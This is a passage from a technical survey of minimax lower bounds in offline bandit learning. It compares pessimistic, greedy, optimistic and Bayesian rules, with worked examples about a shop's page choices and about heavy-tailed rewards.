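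Fixed datasets rarely contain the same number of rewards from every arm. Number the arms so that n₁ ≤ n₂ ≤ … ≤ n_K, and let σ = 1. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proved that for some constant c, every algorithm has

worst-case expected suboptimality ≥ c × max over m of √( max(1, log m) / n_m )

The means in the theorem lie between 0 and 1, so the counts must be large enough to keep the right-hand side below 1. With m = 1, the bound is of order 1/√n₁, so it depends on the arm with the fewest observed rewards, however many the others have.

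In the proof of the m = 1 case, arm 1's mean is D above or D below the common mean of the other arms, with equal probability, and the learner knows that common mean. The best rule picks arm 1 when its sample mean is above the common mean. It errs with probability Φ(−D√n₁), so its average loss is DΦ(−D√n₁). The largest value of this loss over D is about 0.17/√n₁. Xiao and colleagues bound the probability more loosely and get 1/(13√n₁), or about 0.077/√n₁.

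For exactly two arms we can find the minimax loss. Another pair of instances in Xiao and colleagues' paper changes each arm's mean in inverse proportion to its number of rewards. The evidence then depends only on the difference between the sample means, and the same argument as for equal counts gives

minimax loss ≈ 0.17σ √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Page 1 of the shop had 800 visitors and page 3 had 40. If we treat the rewards as Gaussian with σ = 0.5, the minimax loss for these two pages is 0.0138. Unlimited data on page 1 would reduce it only to 0.0134, while 40 more visitors to page 3 would reduce it to 0.0100.

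The logarithm in the theorem comes from having many arms that might look good by luck. Suppose that one of 1,000 arms, chosen at random, has mean 0.25, the rest have mean 0, and we have 100 rewards from each. The best possible rule again picks the arm with the highest sample mean. But the highest sample mean among the other 999 arms averages 0.32, so the rule picks one of them about 76% of the time. Its expected loss is about 0.19, nearly eight times the minimax loss for two arms with the same number of rewards each.

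For unequal counts, Xiao and colleagues choose one of the first m arms at random and give it mean D. They set D so that each of the other m − 1 arms has a sample mean above D with probability at least about 1/(2m), which makes D of order √(log m/n_m). The good arm's sample mean is below D half the time. When it is, and any arm with at least as many observed rewards has a sample mean above D, even the best rule picks the wrong arm. This happens often enough that the average suboptimality is at least D/40.

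Because the bound takes the maximum over m, either a single rarely pulled arm or a large group of arms can determine it. If 999 arms have 100 rewards each, the group contributes √(log 1000/100), or 0.26 before multiplying by the constant. Another arm with 25 rewards contributes 0.20, so it doesn't change the bound, but with 10 rewards it would contribute 0.32.

This theorem is consistent with the pessimistic rule's guarantee, even though the theorem depends on the smallest number of rewards from any arm and the guarantee depends on the number from the best arm. The worst case covers every assignment of means to arms, including those where the best arm has the fewest rewards, and in those instances the two numbers are the same.

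Suppose arm A has 10,000 rewards and arm B has 25, with σ = 0.5 and rewards between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.01, the pessimistic rule is guaranteed to lose at most 0.035 if A is best and 0.69 if B is best. The minimax loss is 0.017, which comes from a pair of instances with a gap of 0.075 between the arms, one with A ahead and the other with B ahead. When A is ahead, the pessimistic rule almost never errs. When B is ahead, where its guarantee is weaker, it picks A more than 99% of the time and loses nearly the full 0.075.

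### A bound in terms of the best arm

No bound of order 1/√n can hold separately for each choice of best arm. If A is always best, the rule "always pick A" loses nothing. A lower bound that matches the pessimistic guarantee must therefore compare the loss in each instance with the number of rewards from that instance's best arm. Jin and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. In bandit notation, it states that for every algorithm there are an instance and a dataset design for which

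E[ suboptimality × √(1 + n_a*) ] ≥ c

where n_a* is the number of rewards from the best arm and c is a constant. The 1 comes from a small correction that their method uses to avoid dividing by zero. Their general theorem covers problems with several steps whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. There, the suboptimality is divided by a sum of uncertainties along the best policy's path.

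The hard problem in the proof is effectively a bandit. The learner first chooses an arm, which determines its chance of reaching a state where the reward is 1 instead of 0 on each of the remaining H − 1 steps, and its later actions have no effect. Every arm has success probability p except one, which has a higher probability p*. That arm is arm 1 in one instance and arm 2 in the other.

With 100 records from each of arms 1 and 2, the proof uses p* ≈ 0.511 and p ≈ 0.489. The divergence between the two datasets is then at most ½. By Pinsker's inequality, the two error probabilities sum to at least ½, so in at least one of the two instances, the learner is wrong at least a quarter of the time. For a single step of reward, the suboptimality is therefore at least 0.0054. Multiplying by √100 gives 0.054, compared with about 0.12 from the exact Gaussian calculation.

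Jin and colleagues' proof assumes that the counts of the two competing arms are within a constant factor of each other. If one count were much larger, swapping the two means would change the mean of the frequently pulled arm, and the learner could easily detect the change.

We can remove this restriction by changing only the arm with fewer rewards. Let n₂ ≤ n₁, fix arm 1's mean at 0, and let arm 2's mean be either −h or h, with h = σ/(2√n₂). The divergence is again ½, so in one of the two instances the expected loss is at least h/4 = σ/(8√n₂). If arm 2 is best in that instance, n_a* = n₂ and this bound equals σ/(8√n_a*). If arm 1 is best, n_a* = n₁ ≥ n₂, so the bound is at least σ/(8√n_a*). Therefore, for any two counts and any algorithm, some instance has an expected loss of at least σ/(8√n_a*).

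Jin and colleagues describe the intrinsic uncertainty in their decomposition as "impossible to eliminate". The theorem proves that no algorithm can keep its loss far below 1/√n_a* in every instance, but more data on the best arm reduces this limit. The actual loss can also be much smaller than the limit. In the table above, increasing the gap from 0.1 to 1 leaves n_a* unchanged but removes practically all of the suboptimality.

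Nor does the theorem identify one term of the decomposition as the unavoidable one. When every arm has the same number of rewards, the greedy and pessimistic rules always pick the same arm and lose the same amount. For the shop's first two pages, with 100 visitors each and δ = 0.05, the average loss of 0.012 splits up as follows:

| Part of the loss | Greedy estimates | Pessimistic estimates |
|---|---|---|
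| Overestimate of the chosen arm | 0.022 | −0.126 |
| Underestimate of the best arm | 0 | 0.148 |
| Best arm's estimate minus the chosen arm's | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| Suboptimality | 0.012 | 0.012 |

Subtracting the same width from both estimates moves 0.148 from the spurious correlation term to the intrinsic uncertainty term without changing the decision. The same loss therefore looks like spurious correlation under the greedy rule and like intrinsic uncertainty under the pessimistic rule. A lower bound limits the total loss, but the split between terms depends on the estimates used in the decomposition.

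Jin and colleagues also observe that even someone who knew the best policy in advance couldn't estimate the relevant rewards with an error below order 1/√n_a*. That bound applies only to estimation, so the proof with two instances is needed to establish the limit on decisions. In their general linear setting, the upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor that grows with the number of features and steps. For a plain bandit, confidence widths from Hoeffding's inequality leave only a logarithmic gap between the bounds.

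### What the behaviour policy reveals

If the arms in the dataset were drawn from a behaviour policy b, the best arm supplies N b(a*) rewards on average. Rashidinejad and colleagues describe this coverage with the single-policy concentrability coefficient, C*. In general, it is the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in some situation and how often the data contain that action in that situation. In a bandit with one best arm it is

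C* = 1/b(a*)

C* equals 1 if the behaviour policy always pulls the best arm, and K if it pulls all K arms equally often. For the shop's three pages, where page 3 is best and has b = 0.05, C* is 20. C* depends only on how often the behaviour policy pulls the best arm, so it can be small even when the data contain almost nothing about most of the bad arms.

For C* of at least 2, every algorithm has a worst-case loss of at least order √(C*/N), capped at a constant. This rate follows from the two-arm argument above. Suppose b chooses one arm with probability 1/C* and the other arm the rest of the time, and the rarer arm is either slightly better or slightly worse. The data contain N/C* rewards from the rarer arm on average, so in at least one of the two cases the loss is at least (σ/8)√(C*/N). The pessimistic rule attains this rate up to a logarithmic factor.

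Below 2, this argument fails because the best arm must supply more than half of the records on average, and two arms can't both do that. The frequencies themselves then show which arm is best, and the learner can ignore the rewards and pick the most-played arm. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that its expected loss is at most

exp( −N × KL(½ ‖ 1/C*) )

where the KL divergence is between two coins with those probabilities of heads. At C* = 1.5 and N = 1,000, the bound is below 10⁻²⁵. At C* = 1.9 it is still about 0.25, because a slight majority takes many records to show up reliably. Their lower bound for C* between 1 and 2 is also exponentially small in N.

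The pessimistic rule is not optimal in this range because it doesn't use the assumption that the behaviour policy favours the best arm. Suppose there are two arms with σ = 0.5 and a gap of 0.02, and the better arm supplies two-thirds of 1,000 records on average. With δ = 1/N and the counts set to their averages, the pessimistic rule picks the worse arm about 6% of the time and loses about 0.001 on average. This loss is small in practice, but far larger than the loss from choosing the most-played arm.

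Wider confidence intervals would help here, because the pessimistic rule picks the most-played arm when the intervals are very wide. But Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single choice of width gives the best rate at both C* = 1.5 and C* = 6. Widths large enough to give an exponentially small loss at C* = 1.5 make the rule depend too little on the observed rewards at C* = 6.

A learner also needs an outside reason to believe that C* is below 2. If one arm supplies two-thirds of the records and another supplies one-third, C* is 1.5 or 3 depending on which arm is best, which the learner doesn't know. The assumption that C* is below 2 might be justified if the records come from an expert's decisions. If it is wrong, the most-played arm can be a bad one, and more data will make the learner pick it more consistently.

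The picture changes once there are at least two kinds of visitor and a separate bandit for each. Let S be the number of visitor types. C* is now the largest ratio, over the types, between a type's share of future visitors and the share of records that show that type with its best arm. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the minimax loss is

√( S(C* − 1)/N ) + S/N

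and that the pessimistic rule attains it for every C*. With ten types and 10,000 records, this is 0.001 at C* = 1, 0.011 at C* = 1.1 and 0.033 at C* = 2.

Even a C* close to 1 no longer guarantees that each type's best arm is its most-played arm. At C* = 1.1, about 9% of the records can show arms that aren't the best for their visitor. These records could all come from types that together make up 10% of future visitors. Within that group, a worse arm can appear as often as the best one, so the learner can't identify the best arm from play counts and has to rely on rewards.

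In general the group can make up a share C* − 1 of future visitors. If it contains about S types, each type has on the order of N(C* − 1)/S records, so the loss for visitors in the group is of order √(S/(N(C* − 1))). Multiplying this by the group's share gives the first term of the minimax loss. The S/N term comes from types missing from the records. A type that makes up 1/N of visitors is missing about 37% of the time, and there can be nearly S such types.

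### Many bandits in one problem

In problems with many states, where each action also affects the next state, a lower-bound proof can build a small bandit problem into each state. Chen and colleagues do this for problems that continue indefinitely with discounted rewards, where a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now. If the reward at each step is at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ), so 1/(1 − γ) acts as an effective number of steps.

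Each of S − 1 states gives a reward of 1 per step and has two actions. One action, which differs from state to state and is unknown to the learner, makes the learner slightly more likely to stay in that state. A learner that leaves usually ends up in a state with a reward of only 4/7 per step. For γ = 0.9 and a target loss of ε = 0.01, the learner stays with probability about 0.925 under the better action and about 0.875 under the other. Finding the better action in a state is therefore a two-armed bandit problem in which the observed outcome is whether the learner stayed.

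A policy with a loss of at most ε must give the better action an average probability of at least 23/24 across these states. The proof uses at least e^((S−1)/8) patterns of better actions, any two of which differ in at least an eighth of the states. Such a policy would reveal the true pattern. Fano's inequality then implies that the data must contain an amount of information proportional to S.

Only about a fraction 1/C* of the records come from the states with hidden bandits. The two staying probabilities differ by an amount of order (1 − γ)²ε, and the variance of a single stay-or-leave outcome is of order 1 − γ. Each useful record therefore provides information of order (1 − γ)³ε². Dividing the information needed by the information per record gives a required sample size of order

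N ≥ S C* / ( (1 − γ)³ ε² )

If there are fewer records than a constant times this amount, every algorithm has some instance on which it loses more than ε with probability at least ¼. The theorem applies when C* is above 2 and ε is sufficiently small. Raising the effective horizon from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the required number of records by 1,000 if ε stays the same, but only by 10 if ε grows in proportion to the total reward.

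Rashidinejad and colleagues' 2021 guarantee for a pessimistic method had (1 − γ)⁵ in the denominator of the number of records needed. At γ = 0.9, that is a hundred times as many records as in the lower bound. Later pessimistic methods have closed this gap up to logarithmic factors.

The formula is only linear in C*, but C* can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In the earlier example, where a reward requires 20 correct choices in a row between two options, C* is about a million if the data come from random choices. Suppose also that the reward is 1 and that the first wrong choice ends the episode.

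No other policy fixed in advance can avoid this problem. There are 2¹⁹, or 524,288, ways to make the first 19 choices, and under any fixed policy their probabilities sum to at most one. At least one sequence therefore has a probability of at most 1 in 524,288. If that is the right sequence, there is a more than 90% chance that 50,000 episodes contain no record of the final choice. The learner can then only guess which final choice is right, so it loses at least 0.45 on average for one of the two possible answers.

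A learner that chooses its own actions can solve the same problem after at most 20 failed episodes. Each failure shows which option was wrong at one step, and the learner can repeat the choices it knows are right to reach the next unknown one.

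## Do the bounds show that a learner should be pessimistic?

Lower bounds limit what any rule can achieve, and the pessimistic rule comes close to some of these limits. That alone doesn't show that a learner should be pessimistic, because other rules may come equally close, and different limits may matter to the learner.

In 2020, Jin and colleagues called the policy learned by their pessimistic method the "best effort" given the dataset, because no other policy can do better. That same year, Buckman and colleagues recommended pessimism for its worst-case guarantee, and advised a learner to act as if the truth were as bad as the data plausibly allow. The "best effort" claim is about the worst case, since pessimism doesn't win on every dataset. On the shop's 1,000 records, the greedy rule picked the best page and the pessimistic rule picked the worst. Xiao and colleagues showed in 2021 that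 even in the worst case, many other rules do about as well.

### Three rules with nearly the same guarantee

Xiao and colleagues study rules that compute an index for each arm and pick the arm with the highest index:

index(a) = x̄ₐ + α/√nₐ

The learner sets the constant α without looking at the rewards. Setting α = 0 gives the greedy rule. For σ = 1, a confidence width is β/√nₐ with β = √(2 log(K/δ)), so α = −β gives the pessimistic rule. Setting α = β gives an optimistic rule, which picks the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. Optimism makes sense in adaptive play, where trying an arm whose mean is uncertain produces information, but it seems a strange choice when no more data will arrive.

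Yet Xiao and colleagues prove that, for a suitable δ, every α between −β and β has a worst-case expected suboptimality of at most

12 √( log(K/δ) / n_min )

where n_min is the smallest number of rewards from any arm. The minimax lower bound is at least a constant times 1/√n_min, so all these rules are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

The chosen arm has the highest index, so the loss is at most the amount by which the best arm's index is too low plus the amount by which the chosen arm's index is too high. Each amount is at most one width of sampling error plus one width of deliberate adjustment, so the loss is at most four widths of the least-sampled arm. This proof still works if α differs from arm to arm. A rule that is optimistic about some arms and pessimistic about others therefore has the same guarantee, even if that choice is arbitrary.

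But a logarithmic factor can hide large differences. In the earlier example with 10,000 rewards from arm A and 25 from arm B, the minimax loss was 0.017, which the greedy rule attains exactly if we treat the rewards as Gaussian. The pessimistic rule at δ = 0.01 can lose about 0.20 when B is better by about 0.25, and the optimistic rule can lose the same amount when A is better by about 0.25. So for two arms, the greedy rule is better by the plain worst-case criterion, and in this example the other two rules' worst-case losses are more than eleven times as large.

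### Where each rule wins

The three rules need different things from the data. Xiao and colleagues derive a guarantee for each rule on each instance, and the guarantees are strong under these conditions:

| Rule | What the data must contain |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Many rewards from at least one good arm |
| Optimistic | Many rewards from every arm worse than some good arm |
| Greedy | Many rewards from some good arm and from every arm worse than it |

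Suppose the behaviour policy pulled some arms very often and the rest very rarely. If the well-sampled arms include a good one but no bad ones, the pessimistic rule picks a good arm, while the optimistic rule picks an arm with little data, which may be bad. If the well-sampled arms are exactly the bad ones, the pessimistic rule picks a bad arm and the optimistic rule picks a good one.

Xiao and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 100 Gaussian arms, whose means fell from 1 in steps of 0.01. In two datasets, one arm supplied 30% of the rewards and the others supplied equal shares of the rest. The pessimistic rule did best both when that arm was the best one and when it was the tenth best. The optimistic rule did best in two other datasets, one in which the behaviour policy almost never pulled the best arm and one in which it almost never pulled any of the ten best.

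The second kind of dataset is rarer if an arm's coverage is unrelated to its expected reward. Suppose m of the K arms, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the others have one reward each. The pessimistic rule then has a better guarantee than the optimistic rule unless the m well-sampled arms are the m worst. The chance of that is 1 in 252 with ten arms and five well sampled, but 1 in 2 with two arms and one well sampled.

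Guarantees can be loose, so Xiao and colleagues also counted how often each rule actually performed best. With two arms, the pessimistic and optimistic rules were each best on half the instances. For larger K, they generated up to 10,000 instances in which a random half or quarter of the arms had 100 rewards each. The share of instances on which the pessimistic rule was best rose quickly towards 1 as K grew.

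This is good evidence for pessimism when there are many arms and very uneven data, but that evidence depends on how Xiao and colleagues drew the instances. The case for pessimism would be stronger if the behaviour policy favoured good arms. Optimism would do better in the unusual situation where a shop's newest designs are its best but it has barely tested them.

### Why no rule is near-optimal on every instance

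The worst case doesn't separate the rules, but we can also compare them on each instance. Xiao and colleagues call a rule sensible if its worst-case loss is within some constant factor of the minimax loss, which excludes rules such as "always pick arm 1". They prove that, with fixed data, no rule comes close on every instance to the lowest loss that any sensible rule has there.

Take two Gaussian arms with σ = 1. The proof uses two mirrored instances:

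- Instance 1 has means λ + η/n₁ and λ − η/n₂, so arm 1 is better.
- Instance 2 has means λ − η/n₁ and λ + η/n₂, so arm 2 is better by the same gap.

The likelihood of the data under instance 1 divided by its likelihood under instance 2 is exp(2η(x̄₁ − x̄₂)), which depends only on the difference between the sample means. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test that compares this ratio with a threshold has the smallest error probability in one instance among all tests with a given error probability in the other. We therefore need only consider rules that pick arm 1 when x̄₁ − x̄₂ exceeds some threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the error in instance 2 and increases it in instance 1. The larger of the two errors is smallest when the threshold is zero, which is the greedy rule. Every rule therefore loses at least as much as the greedy rule in one of the two instances.

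Now consider a slightly biased rule that picks arm 1 unless arm 2's sample mean is ahead by more than 1/√n, where both arms have n rewards. Its worst-case loss is about 2.3 times the minimax loss, so it counts as sensible if the allowed factor is at least that large. In instance 1 it does much better than the greedy rule, and the opposite bias does equally well in instance 2. With a gap of 0.5:

| Rewards per arm | Greedy loss | Loss of the rule biased towards the better arm | Ratio |
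|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.066 | 0.017 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.000006 | 18 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻²⁹ | about 3 × 10⁻³³ | 3,700 |

The ratio grows without limit, so no rule can stay within a constant factor of the benchmark in both instances. Xiao and colleagues conclude that any reasonable algorithm is equally optimal or not optimal, depending on the instance.

That conclusion needs care, because the ratio is largest where the losses are too small to matter. A shop has no reason to prefer a loss of 10⁻³³ to one of 10⁻²⁹. The theorem rules out one way of ranking the rules, but it doesn't show that they do equally well in practice.

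In adaptive play, by contrast, the Lai–Robbins bound is a benchmark of this kind for cumulative regret, and KL-UCB and Thompson sampling match it on every instance. The learner can pull a doubtful arm again, so it can protect itself against the alternative instance with about (log T)/KL extra pulls. A learner with fixed data cannot collect more samples, so it can reduce the chance of wrongly rejecting arm 1 only by increasing the chance of wrongly rejecting arm 2.

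### Weighting instances by difficulty

Xiao and colleagues offer a criterion that does favour pessimism. They divide the loss in each instance by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's mean, then take the worst case over instances. The difficulty is defined for an estimator that is given the identity of the best arm, so it is of order 1/√n_a*, where n_a* is the number of rewards from that arm.

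Under this criterion the pessimistic rule's worst ratio is at most of order √(log N), while the ratios of the greedy and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily large. The proof for those two rules uses one arm with a growing number of rewards and another with a single reward. The table uses 10,000 rewards for arm 1, one reward for arm 2, σ = 1, a gap of 0.1 and δ = 0.01.

| Better arm | Average error of its sample mean | Pessimistic loss | Greedy loss | Optimistic loss |
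|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.008 | 0.00004 | 0.046 | 0.100 |
| Arm 2 | 0.80 | 0.100 | 0.046 | 0.00004 |

Without weights, the greedy rule has the smallest worst-case loss of the three. After we divide by the difficulty in the second column, the worst ratio is 0.13 for the pessimistic rule, 5.8 for the greedy rule and 12.5 for the optimistic rule. More data on arm 1 would raise the last two figures. Dividing by the difficulty makes a loss count more when the best arm has plenty of data and less when it has little, and the pessimistic rule makes its mistakes when the best arm has little data.

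This criterion may favour pessimism by construction. The pessimistic guarantee is twice the best arm's confidence width, and the weighting divides by roughly that width. With two arms, the optimistic rule never loses more than twice the *worse* arm's width while the widths hold, so dividing by the difficulty of estimating the worse arm's mean would favour optimism just as strongly. Xiao and colleagues describe their result as a characterization of pessimism, which is beneficial when the data are informative about the best arm's value. *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (2022) draws the more sceptical conclusion that pessimism may have no special role in learning from fixed data.

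The same worry applies to the concentrability results of Rashidinejad and colleagues. They fix how well the data cover the best arm and then take the worst case, and for C* of at least 2 the pessimistic rule is nearly optimal. Fixing the best arm's coverage, like weighting by it, holds a rule to a higher standard when the best arm is well covered. That is reasonable if the data come from people who were trying to do well.

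### Doing no worse than before

A better reason for pessimism is that practitioners want some assurance that a new policy won't be worse than the current one, as when a shop changes how it chooses pages. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) therefore measures loss against the behaviour policy as well as against the best arm.

The pessimistic rule does well on this measure, and the reason is simple. The highest lower confidence bound is at least as high as the average of the lower bounds, with each arm weighted by its share nₐ/N of the data. While the widths hold, that average is below the behaviour policy's value by at most twice the average width. Since each width is proportional to 1/√nₐ, the shortfall is at most of order

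Σₐ √nₐ / N

which is never more than √(K/N). Rarely pulled arms have wide intervals, but they count for little in the average. For the optimistic rule, the shortfall can be of order 1/√n_min. With 10,000 rewards from one arm and 25 from the other, these expressions are 0.010 and 0.20. This argument needs no assumption that the behaviour policy was good, although a guarantee of matching a bad policy isn't worth much.

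The pessimistic rule loses this advantage if the learner keeps collecting data for long enough. It may never return to the best arm if that arm was under-sampled, so its worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of further rounds T, while the optimistic rule's grows only like √T, up to logarithms. Sentenac and colleagues conclude that the pessimistic rule is better for short horizons with uneven data and the optimistic rule is better for long horizons.

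They combine optimism and pessimism in an algorithm that keeps a budget for exploration. Each pessimistic pull adds a little to the budget, and the algorithm makes an optimistic pull only when the budget is large enough that its total reward can't fall far below what pessimism would have earned. On both measures, its guarantees are close to the better of the two rules' guarantees, except for an extra regret term that grows as the budget gets stricter. A learner that doesn't know how long its choices will be in use can therefore start out pessimistic and become more optimistic over time.

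### Guaranteed reward or small regret

Xiao and colleagues cite a different kind of support for pessimism, a 1989 theorem in decision theory by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. The theorem assumes several axioms about a person's preferences among uncertain options. Under uncertainty aversion, someone indifferent between two options likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either. Under certainty independence, mixing both options with the same sure payoff doesn't change which one the person prefers. Together with more routine axioms, these imply that the person acts as if they judged each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions. If the set consists of all the means inside the confidence intervals, the best option is the arm with the highest lower confidence bound.

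But the theorem doesn't require that set. A set can have just one member, so a person with a single prior also satisfies every axiom, and that person has no reason to subtract a confidence width from any estimate. The axioms therefore permit pessimism but don't determine how pessimistic a learner should be.

They also concern reward, whereas most of the bounds in this literature concern suboptimality. For a known instance, maximizing reward is the same as minimizing suboptimality, since suboptimality is a constant minus the reward. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* points out that the two goals can differ in the worst case over a set of possible instances. Suppose the shop's data put page 1's rate between 0.48 and 0.52 and page 2's between 0.39 and 0.71. Page 1 has the higher guaranteed rate, 0.48. But page 1's rate could be as much as 0.71 − 0.48 = 0.23 below page 2's,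 while page 2's could be at most 0.52 − 0.39 = 0.13 below page 1's.

With two arms, the single arm that minimises this worst-case regret is always the one whose interval has the higher midpoint, which is the greedy choice when the intervals are symmetric. Randomising between the arms reduces the regret further. Showing page 1 to 36% of visitors and page 2 to the rest limits the expected loss to 0.083 per visitor. Buckman and colleagues switch between the two goals, judging algorithms by worst-case suboptimality but recommending the policy with the highest worst-case value. The survey treats the choice of goal as a matter of preference. This seems right, because a clinic that must meet a minimum standard of care has a reason to maximise guaranteed reward that a shop testing page layouts may lack.

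### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian learner keeps the dataset fixed and averages over the instances that could have produced it. An arm's posterior mean is its expected reward averaged over those instances, so picking the arm with the highest posterior mean gives the lowest average suboptimality. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty cannot lower that average. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) reports simulations over many bandits drawn from the prior, in which a greedy policy earned more on average than a pessimistic one using the same estimates.

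Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, reach a similar conclusion for a more cautious goal. They seek the policy with the smallest limit on regret that holds with, say, 95% posterior probability. They call relying on lower confidence bounds "inherently flawed" for this purpose, because an uncertain arm may also be much better than it looks. In the shop's case, suppose the posterior for page 1 has mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.01, and the posterior for page 2 has mean 0.55 and standard deviation 0.10, which gives roughly the intervals above. The 95% limit on regret is 0.22 for page 1 and 0.12 for page 2, yet the pessimistic rule picks page 1. The paper's algorithm minimises upper bounds on the regret and may randomise among arms. It beat a pessimistic method in the paper's synthetic tests.

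None of this justifies the greedy rule based on raw sample means, which, unlike posterior means, don't correct for arms that got lucky on little data. The Bayesian results also hold only on average over the prior. If the prior overestimates the rewards of arms with little data, the learner will keep picking arms with lower rewards than it expects, and it can't discover the error from a fixed dataset. The pessimistic guarantee needs no prior, which may explain why pessimism remains the standard approach in theory. In 2026, Chen and colleagues still use the pessimistic rule for bandits to introduce what they treat as a central principle of learning from fixed data.

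## Which assumptions shrink or enlarge the unavoidable error?

Every lower bound so far depends on which instances are possible and on how the learner gets its rewards. The proofs all need at least two instances that the assumptions allow, data that look much the same in each, and a mistake that incurs a loss. Changing an assumption can affect any of these. For example, if the shop records the profit from each visitor instead of a yes or no, the proofs can use many more pairs of instances.

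### Rare, extreme rewards

For Gaussian rewards with a known σ, two instances with very different means give visibly different data. This need not be true if rewards can follow any distribution on the real numbers. If a reward of 1,000,000 randomly replaces one in 10,000 of an arm's rewards, the arm's mean rises by about 100, but 99% of datasets with 100 rewards from that arm contain no such replacement. A larger replacement would raise the mean further and be no easier to detect.

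*The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) proved that without limits on the tails, no useful confidence interval for a mean exists at any finite sample size. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a version for rewards with no upper or lower limit. A 95% interval that is valid for every distribution with a finite mean must contain any given number with probability at least 95%, whatever the true distribution. It therefore contains both a billion and minus a billion at least 90% of the time.

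Assuming a finite variance doesn't help if the variance could be arbitrarily large. Suppose an insurer earns 1 on 999 of every 1,000 policies and loses 999 on the other, so the mean is zero. About 90% of samples of 100 policies contain no loss. Every policy in such a sample earned 1, so the sample's standard deviation is zero and the usual confidence interval shrinks to the single point 1, which excludes the true mean. Romano (2004), in *On Non-parametric Testing, the Uniform Behaviour of the t-test, and Related Problems*, notes that for most nonparametric models the standard t-test has a worst-case false-alarm rate of 100% at every sample size. For any one distribution with finite variance, the usual interval becomes accurate as the sample grows, but no single sample size is enough for every such distribution.

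Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026), in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, measure how bad a distribution is with a number α between 0 and 1. It is roughly the share of the variance that comes from rewards of moderate size. The best possible interval then has a length of order

σ√( log(1/δ) / (nα) )

so nα acts as an effective sample size. At δ = 0.05, the insurer's α is 0.001 for any sample of fewer than about 3,000 policies, and 100 policies are worth a tenth of one. From about 3,000 policies on, when the sample contains three losses on average, α is 1. But the insurer has to know this in advance. Hammouda and colleagues prove that an interval that allows for a small α must be long even when the data come from a distribution with a large one.

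*Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) restores part of what is lost by assuming only that rewards are non-negative, which is enough for valid tests of a mean. Rare large rewards can still raise the mean without appearing in the sample, but no rare event can lower it by much, so data can rule out a small mean but not a large one. A learner could therefore compute the lower confidence bounds that the pessimistic rule needs, but it could not bound that rule's loss, because the best arm's true mean could be far above its lower bound.

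### Slower rates for heavy tails

Learning is possible but slow for many classes of reward distributions that allow heavier tails than a Gaussian but still limit them. *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) assumes that, for a reward X, the average of |X|ᵖ is at most 1 for some known p between 1 and 2. The variance can be infinite when p is below 2.

The lower bound uses arms that usually give no reward and occasionally give a large one. With p = 1.5, suppose one arm gives a reward of 25 with probability 0.8% and another gives 25 with probability 0.4%, so their means are 0.2 and 0.1. The divergence between them is about 0.0012 per reward, compared with 0.005 for Gaussian arms with σ = 1 and the same gap. To reduce the gap to 0.01, the proof uses larger and rarer rewards of 2,500, with probabilities of 0.0008% and 0.0004%. The divergence then falls by a factor of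 1,000, compared with 100 for Gaussian arms.

In general the divergence per reward is of order D^(p/(p−1)) instead of D², where D is the gap. The error in an estimated mean therefore shrinks only as n^(−(p−1)/p). At p = 1.5 this is n^(−1/3), and halving the error takes eight times as many rewards. For cumulative regret, the worst case is at least

0.01 × K^((p−1)/p) × T^(1/p)

With 10 arms and a million rounds, this is 32 at p = 2 and 215 at p = 1.5.

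At p = 2 the bound has order √(KT), so a finite variance is enough for the usual rate. But to get confidence intervals of the usual width, the learner has to replace the sample mean, which one extreme reward can badly distort. One replacement is the median of means, which splits an arm's rewards into blocks (37 at δ = 0.01) and averages each block. It then takes the median of these averages, so an extreme reward distorts only one of the values being compared.

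These algorithms need to know p and the limit on the average of |X|ᵖ. *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti, Marsigli and colleagues, 2023) proves that a learner who lacks either number can't achieve the same worst-case regret without a further assumption. The paper's algorithm nearly achieves it if the best arm's rewards beyond any given size average zero or less, so that discarding extreme rewards never makes that arm look worse on average. For a learner who knows both numbers, the lower bound is the same with or without this assumption.

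### When nothing beats guessing

A learner who tosses a coin between two arms in each of T rounds has regret TD/2, where D is the gap between the arms' means. *Minimax Lower Bounds for the Two-Armed Bandit Problem* (Kulkarni and Lugosi, 1997) shows that for some classes of instances no rule has a noticeably better guarantee. In one such class, arm 2 has a known mean of zero, and arm 1 is Gaussian with mean D or −D and a variance that could be anything.

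A short version of the proof uses Pinsker's inequality. The histories in the two cases have a total variation distance of at most D√T/σ, and the learner's choices can differ between them by no more than that. Therefore

larger of the two regrets ≥ (TD/2) × (1 − D√T/σ)

With D = 1, σ = 100,000 and a million rounds, every rule loses at least 495,000, which is 99% of what a coin toss loses. In the proof of the √(KT) bound, D had to shrink as T grew to keep the two instances hard to tell apart. Here σ can grow instead, so the loss from each mistake doesn't have to shrink.

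Kulkarni and Lugosi prove the same statement for yes-or-no rewards, where it is much less alarming. The variance of such rewards is at most 0.25, so the hard instances must have tiny gaps between expected rewards. For example, if two pages sell at rates near 50% that differ by 0.0001, no rule can do much better than guessing over 10,000 visitors, but guessing loses only half a sale on average.

### Rewards recorded with a bias

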